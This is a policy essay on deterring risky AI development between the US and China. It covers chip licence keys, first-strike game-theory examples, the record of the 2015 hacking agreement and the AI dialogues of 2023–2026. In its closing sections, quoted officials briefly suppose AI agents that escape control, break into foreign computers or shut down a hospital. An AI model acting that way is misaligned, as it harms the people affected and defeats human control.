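Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that the theory lacks what made nuclear deterrence effective. A missile launch is unmistakable and the victim knows who fired, but AI improves gradually, perhaps in concealed data centres, so a government would struggle to say which step justified an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat to stop a project doesn't depend on retaliation or on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage. They suggest one red line, a huge fleet of AI systems doing AI research without people, and say that by most projections such a fleet would need months or years to reach superintelligence. They also think vagueness can help. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American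 power grid.

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers who discover interference can restore an earlier copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. In the war games Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects but never stopped one. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and would reveal its intentions by doing so.

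Operating licences would meet this objection better, because a refusal affects every governed chip. They also suit Abecassis's own recommendation to draw the red lines earlier, around chip production or large concentrations of computing power, where a rival can see them.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, point out a different problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A country that halts its project under threat loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it has little reason to halt. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this passage but think the threat would still steer a country away from the riskiest kinds of research. A licence would again help, because a government can restore it once the other side complies, but can't restore a bombed data centre.

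Licences would do less to make the threat of a shutdown credible. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would dare to attack American data centres, since the United States said in its 2018 nuclear policy review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Refusing to sign a licence looks milder than hacking, but if the refusal shut down hospitals and banks, Washington might treat it like a cyberattack.

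Unlike most weapons, the power to refuse permission would survive an attack. Destroying the signing centre would only stop new permissions from being issued, so the attacker's own chips would still stop working when their existing permission expired. Stealing the key would work better, because the attacker could then license its own chips. Petrie would guard against theft by requiring several parties to use a key together. He would also keep backups in different places, because losing every copy would disable the chips for good, but each backup gives a thief another target.

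### Shooting first

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, describes a danger that would remain even with licences. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and strike. Beijing knows that Washington could make this mistake, so it has a reason to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race itself and count on inspections and regular talks to reduce the risk.

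The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this kind of spiral in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and called it "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder can guess this, which gives him a reason to shoot first.

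A small example with invented numbers shows how much fear it would take. Suppose every chip needs a licence signed by both governments, so either can refuse to sign for the other's chips while still signing for its own. A crisis lasts ten days. A country loses 1 point for each day its governed chips are disabled and gains half a point for each day its rival's are. If one government disables the other's chips, the victim responds in kind, but the attacker's chips keep running for four more days. The table gives America's result first and China's second.

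| | China waits | China disables first |
|---|---|---|
| America waits | 0, 0 | −7, −1 |
| America disables first | −1, −7 | −5, −5 |

A government that moves first gains 5 points from its rival's ten-day outage and loses 6 from its own six-day outage. The rival loses 10 points and gains 3 from the same outages. If both governments move at the same time, each loses 10 points and gains 5.

Neither government wants to disable a rival that is sure to wait, because −1 is worse than 0. Against a rival that is sure to strike, disabling is better, because −5 beats −7. If Washington thinks Beijing will strike with probability *p*, disabling first pays when

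*−1 × (1 − p) − 5p > −7p*

which is true when *p* is above one third. So if Washington thought there was a 25 per cent chance, it would wait. A frightening intelligence report that raised the figure to 40 per cent would change its mind. Beijing can work this out too, and would become more afraid as it saw Washington approach the limit.

The length of the head start changes the answer a great deal:

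| Days before the attacker's own chips stop | Disabling first pays if the chance of attack is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | never pays |
| 2 | 75% |
| 4 | 33% |
| More than 5 | always pays |

If one country switches off the other's chips by sending a command, its head start lasts as long as the victim needs to establish that the outage is not a fault, decide what to do and respond. Advance warning shortens that time. An automatic response would remove the head start, but then an ordinary malfunction could shut down both countries' chips.

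With licences, the head start is the gap between the two expiry dates. Suppose licences for American chips expire on the first of each month and those for Chinese chips on the fifteenth. Beijing could collect its renewals on the fifteenth, refuse to renew the American licences on the first of the next month, and keep its own chips running for another two weeks. If all the licences expired on the same day, neither side could do this.

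### Who would miss the chips more

The analysis so far has assumed that both countries have the same amount to lose. The next table removes the head start and changes only the losses, on the assumption that a shutdown hurts a country in proportion to the share of its computing power that the keys cover. If keys go into all American chips and no Chinese ones, the earlier estimates for chips added in 2026 put that share at 100 per cent for America and 46 per cent for China.

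| Arrangement | America's loss | China's loss | America's result if it disables | China's result if it disables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys in both countries' chips | 10 | 10 | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| Keys only in American chips sold to China | 0 | 0.2 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Keys in all American chips | 10 | 4.6 | −7.7 | +0.4 |
| The same, but smuggled chips escape | 10 | 2.7 | −8.7 | +2.3 |
| Keys in all American chips, with an American reserve that can do half the work | 5 | 4.6 | −2.7 | −2.1 |

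A government gains by switching off its rival's chips whenever its own loss is less than half its rival's, even if the rival retaliates at once. With keys in all American chips, China's loss would be slightly less than half of America's. China would rather lose its Nvidia chips and carry on with Huawei's than see America keep all its chips, so Washington could not deter it by threatening to retaliate. Beijing could still threaten Washington, and could use that threat as leverage without ever refusing a licence.

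The limit is one half only because the example values a rival's outage at half a point a day. In peacetime a government might gain almost nothing from shutting down its rival's data centres, and then even a lopsided scheme could go years without a shutdown. In a war over Taiwan the gain might be close to a full point a day, and a small difference in dependence would be enough to make a shutdown attractive. Sanctions or the risk of a military response would discourage a shutdown, and could easily outweigh a gain of 0.4, but perhaps not one of 2.3.

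What the chips are used for matters as much as how many there are. Suppose hospitals, banks and the armed forces each account for a third of the damage from a shutdown. If America ran its banks and armed forces on chips that need no licence, its loss would fall from 10 to 3.3, and China would lose 2.9 points by disabling the rest. If China then did the same, its own loss would fall to about 1.5, and it would again gain from disabling America's chips, because the ratio between the two losses would be back where it started. The gain would be only about 0.1, so a modest penalty could deter China.

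Protecting one country can also make it more willing to attack. Exempting America's banks and armed forces, which removed China's incentive to attack, would have given America one. With the exemption and a four-day head start, America would gain 2.3 points by disabling China's chips and lose 2.0. Before the exemption, it would have gained the same 2.3 but lost 6.

Some critics of MAIM at RAND prefer to reduce the damage that any attack could do. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI systems more resilient and able to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, whoever wins the race. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests combining resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. The example supports them if both countries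 become more resilient together and resilience means reserves and backup systems that work without a licence.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is to make licences expire slowly. If licences last 90 days and a ten-day crisis begins at a random moment, there is about an 11 per cent chance that they run out during the crisis. With monthly licences, the chance is 33 per cent. If operators always renewed with at least 30 days left, a refusal to renew could not stop any chips in the first month, so diplomats would have that long to respond. The security blocks would also have to retain their allowance through a power cut, which they don't do in Petrie's main design.

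A slow switch is a weak enforcement tool, however. By the earlier estimate, China's home clusters could finish a training run at today's frontier in about 60 days, so under a 90-day licence China could cheat and finish before its chips locked. The governments could use short licences for the largest training clusters and long ones for everything else, provided that the chips on long licences could not be joined into a cluster.

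Issuing one licence file for every chip in both countries would remove the head start. A government that refused to sign would stop its own chips on the same day as its rival's. A shared file is the best protection against a surprise attack when both countries depend on governed chips, but it does nothing when one country hardly needs them. The two governments also could not cut off a single cheating data centre without cutting off everyone else.

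Exempting hospitals, banks and the armed forces would protect the services whose loss would do the most harm, but the exempt chips could also train AI models. If a fifth of America's 31 million H100-equivalents were exempt and all of them were diverted, they could complete a frontier training run in about 23 days. Limits on cluster size, or a list of approved models, would make this harder. An exemption for the armed forces would be the most difficult to check, because no military would let a rival's inspectors see what its computers were doing.

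Aarne and Petrie suggest making it harder to cut off a chip by letting it run on a licence from any one of several major states. If only Washington and Beijing issued licences, a chip would stop only when both refused. Neither could then use the switch to attack the other, but they also couldn't use it to enforce anything against each other, because each would license its own chips whatever they were being used for. The switch would still work against thieves and smugglers whom both governments wanted to stop.

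Adding signers offers a middle course. If five governments held keys and a chip needed signatures from any two, it would stop only if at least four refused. The United States and China could each keep their chips running with one ally's help. But an ally that could rescue an innocent country from a hostile shutdown could also protect a guilty one, and the signatures would look the same in both cases. Each additional signature required would make enforcement easier, because one fewer government would have to refuse, but it would also make rescue harder, because a country would need one more ally.

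Aarne and Petrie also mention a narrower veto, covering only new training runs that push beyond the current frontier. In the example, this would nearly eliminate both countries' losses in a short crisis, because existing services would keep running. Each government could still block the work that worries it most. They consider this veto harder to build than a plain off-switch, because the chip would have to recognise a frontier training run even when its owner had split it into pieces or disguised it as something else.

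## How well have earlier US-China technology commitments held?

The best test is the promise about hacking that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in September 2015. Like an agreement on AI chips, it concerned secret conduct that either government could deny. Hacking of American companies from China fell around that time, but by late 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the promise. It is still unclear how much of the fall the promise caused.

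### What Obama and Xi promised

According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on Xi's state visit, neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information. The promise applied only to theft intended to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage.

Ordinary espionage was therefore still allowed. The Obama administration regarded hacking for national security as something all states do, according to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*, a 2018 brief for the Council on Foreign Relations. They add that attacks on defence contractors, or on makers of technology with both civilian and military uses, might also fall outside the promise, since the hackers could have had a military motive. A company that recruited a rival's employee to steal documents would not have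 broken it either, because the theft would not have been "cyber-enabled".

Washington gave up very little, since Obama said his government did not hack for commercial gain in the first place (White House, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). Beijing had no way to check this claim, which came two years after the Snowden disclosures.

China signed the September 2015 agreement under pressure. In April, Obama authorised sanctions on people and organisations behind serious hacking. On 16 September, nine days before the agreement, he called the alleged Chinese theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Newspapers reported that he was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies, which would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington. China sent Meng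 Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate.

Obama kept the threat in place afterwards. He told reporters that the question now was "are words followed by actions?" Xi had warned him privately that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this but wanted Xi to show that the government was not sponsoring the hackers.

The two governments also set up a hotline and a ministerial dialogue, which was to meet twice a year and review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with hacking cases. The fact sheet contains no agreed count of intrusions, no procedure for deciding whether either side had broken the promise, and no penalty for breaking it.

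### The fall in intrusions

The best public figures come from the American security company FireEye, which tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) reports 262 successful network break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries. FireEye's monthly count of active break-ins fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016, according to Segal and Laskai.

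The decline started in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. A further drop came just before Xi's visit, and Beijing may have arranged it to avoid embarrassment. FireEye sees the agreement as one point in a longer change, for which it suggests three causes. Xi was centralising the military's hacking units and cracking down on officers who used state resources for private ends. Public reports, including one by FireEye in 2013 on a Chinese army unit, had exposed the hackers. And in May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers for commercial espionage, the first such charges against a foreign government's personnel.

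The timing fits the indictment, but Xi's reforms also gathered pace in 2014, so the timing doesn't distinguish their effects. Segal and Laskai link the early decline to the creation of the Strategic Support Force, a new branch of the Chinese military for space, cyber and electronic warfare. But Xi created the force only at the end of 2015, so it can't have started the decline.

Hacking may also have fallen by less than FireEye's count did, because a security company can count only the break-ins it finds. Suppose hackers had 100 break-ins under way in both years, and FireEye found 60 per cent of them in 2013 but only 10 per cent in 2016, after the hackers had become more careful. Its count would have dropped from 60 to 10 with no change in the number of break-ins. If FireEye had found 60 per cent in both years, a count of 10 in 2016 would mean that the real number had fallen to about 17.

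American officials, who had other sources of information, agreed that the fall in attacks was real. Intelligence officials quietly agreed with FireEye's claim, according to MIT Technology Review. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since the agreement, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. He was accusing China of violating the agreement at the time, so he had little reason to exaggerate its success.

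Even so, Beijing does not seem to have ordered all the hacking groups to stop. FireEye found no coordinated change in their behaviour. Between September 2015 and June 2016, it saw 13 of them break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group used the same tools to attack chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016. Another stopped breaking into American organisations but used American servers in attacks on targets in Taiwan, India and Japan.

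### The accusations of 2017 and 2018

In November 2017 the Justice Department indicted three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, for hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the satellite navigation company Trimble for commercial advantage. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative published an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices. It found, among other things, that the Chinese government conducted and supported intrusions into American companies' networks to obtain trade secrets. An update that November concluded that China had not fundamentally changed its practices. The Trump administration was using the investigation to justify tariffs, so its conclusions warrant some caution.

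The same month, Joyce said that Chinese behaviour had worsened over the past year and that China was now "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, according to Bloomberg. But he also said that whether China had met the agreement was "not black and white".

On 20 December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with belonging to the hacking group APT10 and working with the Tianjin office of China's Ministry of State Security. Prosecutors said the group had stolen data from at least 45 technology companies and, from about 2014, had broken into companies that manage other firms' computers, which gave it a way into the clients' networks. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the conduct violated China's commitment. The charges remain allegations because neither man has stood trial.

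Beijing denied the accusations and made its own against Washington. In 2013 a foreign ministry spokesman called reports of hacking by the Chinese army irresponsible and unprofessional. After Snowden's disclosures, an editorial in the state-run *Global Times* said American cyber attacks showed the country's "hypocrisy and arrogance". In December 2018 the foreign ministry said the United States had fabricated the new charges and had itself long conducted large-scale cyber theft and surveillance. Washington had told Beijing that spying for national security was acceptable, so the American record did not breach the 2015 promise, but it made the distinction between security and commercial spying look self-serving to Beijing.

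Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return of commercial hacking. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may have used the agreement to gain credit for a change it already planned, which was to move the work from the army's easily detected hackers to more skilled ones at the Ministry of State Security. Or it may have cut back sincerely, then decided that restraint had little point once Washington imposed tariffs and blocked Chinese companies and investments. The APT10 charges favour the first explanation, because the alleged campaign continued through the years when China was supposedly complying. The second fits with Chinese hackers becoming more active in Southeast Asia while they left American companies alone, which suggests the restraint may have been a favour to Washington. Both may be true, since the ministry and the army did not necessarily follow the same policy.

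American officials now believe the agreement put American companies at a disadvantage, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### What a cryptographic key would have mended

The 2015 agreement on hacking had four weaknesses. Victims could rarely prove who had attacked them, the two governments had no common way to measure hacking, the terms were vague, and compliance depended on the state of US-China relations. Keys in AI chips would help a great deal with measurement, partly with proving who was responsible and with vague terms, and only a little with the dependence on wider relations.

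FireEye identified hackers from indirect clues, such as the tools they used, the hours they worked, the language settings in their code, and the kind of data they took. A careful attacker can plant such clues to blame someone else. A chip's signed report is much stronger evidence. The chip would also be in a registered building in a known country, while hackers can attack through servers in other countries.

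But a signature can't show who gave the order. The groups FireEye tracked probably included officials, contractors, criminals and patriotic volunteers, so Beijing could always say that it had not "knowingly" supported them. If a Chinese company used governed chips for a forbidden training run, the chips' reports would prove that the run took place but not that Beijing knew about it. The treaty would therefore have to make each government answerable for every large data centre on its territory. Xi's remark about 1.3 billion people would be a poor excuse here, because large data centres are few and easy to find.

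Verification keys would help most with measuring compliance. After China's 2015 promise on hacking, a month with few detected intrusions could mean either that China was keeping its promise or that its hackers had become harder to detect. With the keys, both governments would see the same reports from the same list of chips, and they would have reason to investigate any registered chip that stopped reporting. For the millions of older chips outside the scheme, a lack of evidence would be as ambiguous as it was for hacking.

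Chips can check only precise claims, so a keyed agreement could not depend on words like "intent", as the 2015 promise did. In early 2016 a suspected Chinese group collected files on navigation software inside an American technology company. Navigation software guides both delivery vans and missiles, so the break-in could have been commercial theft or espionage that the promise permitted. FireEye says it is hard to tell which without knowing how the data were used. Three groups also broke into four companies in the semiconductor industry in the spring of 2016, but FireEye saw no data leave, so these intrusions arguably did not break the promise.

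The same ambiguity has returned with AI. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese entities of using the answers of American models on an "industrial scale" to train their own. The Los Angeles Times noted that the accusation did not extend to the Chinese government. It is also doubtful whether asking a model millions of questions counts as "cyber-enabled theft". A chip can enforce a limit on a training run, such as 10^27 operations, without anyone settling these questions, but it can't detect whether the training data came from another developer's model.

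The last weakness, dependence on the wider relationship, is mostly political, and cryptography can do only a little about it. China could drift back to hacking without announcing that it had left the 2015 agreement. Leaving a verification agreement would be visible the same day, because the reports would stop or the numbers in them would change, but somebody would still have to respond. Obama had the legal power to impose sanctions in 2015, yet more than three years later American officials were still reportedly considering sanctions on the companies that benefited from the hacking. They had evidence and a legal power, but using that power meant harming the relationship.

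A rule under joint signing would survive a trade war better than a promise. But each government could withhold its signature as a bargaining tool, as China has already withheld rare earth exports.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments have since started to make agreements about AI. None of them includes verification, and none covers chips.

Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 to hold the first talks on AI. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024, and the meeting went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, which it saw as an attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks the Chinese found the danger abstract because they did not share the American belief in a coming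 superhuman AI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts they were as uninterested as they claimed. He thinks China was behind because it lacked computing power, not because it had chosen a different path. If he is right, Chinese negotiators will want to discuss getting more chips in any serious negotiation.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Peru and reached the first agreement, which the Los Angeles Times describes as a commitment to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The AFP report in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* describes a narrower commitment to keep humans in control of the decision to fire, which would still allow AI to help with early warning. Sullivan called the agreement "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump team to continue. Trump's team showed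 little interest until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from public release because hackers could have exploited it.

At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that the two sides should discuss American chip exports in separate meetings, to create a better atmosphere. This is sensible advice for starting a dialogue, but the dialogue would then leave out chip exports, on which any shared key depends.

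When Xi visited Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also promised an exchange on the risks and benefits of AI by November. The White House gave no date for opening the channel, and it remained unclear which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports Bessent as saying that the talks could cover autonomous AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors. Trump wanted to call the subject "super intelligence", and China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the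 American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

The incident channel resembles the 2015 hotline and has some of the same gaps. Technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that each country would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and employ technical staff to do it. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack by an AI system that shuts down a hospital. Neither proposal would let one government check what the other reported, so a country could hide an incident by not reporting it.

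Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the Peru agreement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. It would be even harder to verify than the 2015 promise, because no key in a chip can show whether an officer considered an AI system's recommendation or just approved it. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but Washington had not yet published its own. The Reuters report does not mention the exchange the governments had promised to hold by November.

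In the interview, Treasury Secretary Bessent also praised the Commerce Department's November limits on Chinese access to chips. Eleven years after the hacking agreement, he was still citing Chinese cyberattacks as a reason for American laboratories to keep their lead, which he said was the best defence against the "dangerous" Chinese models used in them.

Some people involved think the talks could lead further, though none of them has named chip verification as a goal. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that even a modest agreement could lay a foundation for later cooperation. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance, but wants the United Nations to have the central role, which does not fit well with two governments holding the keys. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations,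 thinks the dialogue could build confidence, but that the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Bloomberg, in the Straits Times report, that the Shenzhen summit would not change America's choice to compete and that "we need not harbour excessive illusions".

The next chance is the G20 summit at Trump's golf club near Miami on 14 and 15 December. The US Treasury announced the dates in February (Gazeta.ru, *В США анонсировали проведение саммита G20 в Майами в 2026 году*, 2026). Washington cut back the agenda and planned to use the summit as a backdrop for a meeting between Trump and Xi (Patrick, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, 2026). The main issues left over from Shenzhen are a tariff cut on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of a trade truce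 that expires on 10 January.
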